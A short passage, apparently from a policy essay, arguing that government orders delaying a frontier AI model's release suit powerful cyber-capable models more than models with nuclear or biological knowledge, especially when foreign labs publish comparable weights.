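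Individual orders make the most sense when a model is well ahead of everything public and a few months' warning would let defenders reduce its main danger. A powerful cyber model could meet both conditions. Delaying the release of a model with nuclear or biological knowledge is less useful, unless officials can renew the order for as long as nobody else has published the same capability. They would be least able to do so when several foreign laboratories were publishing their best weights.
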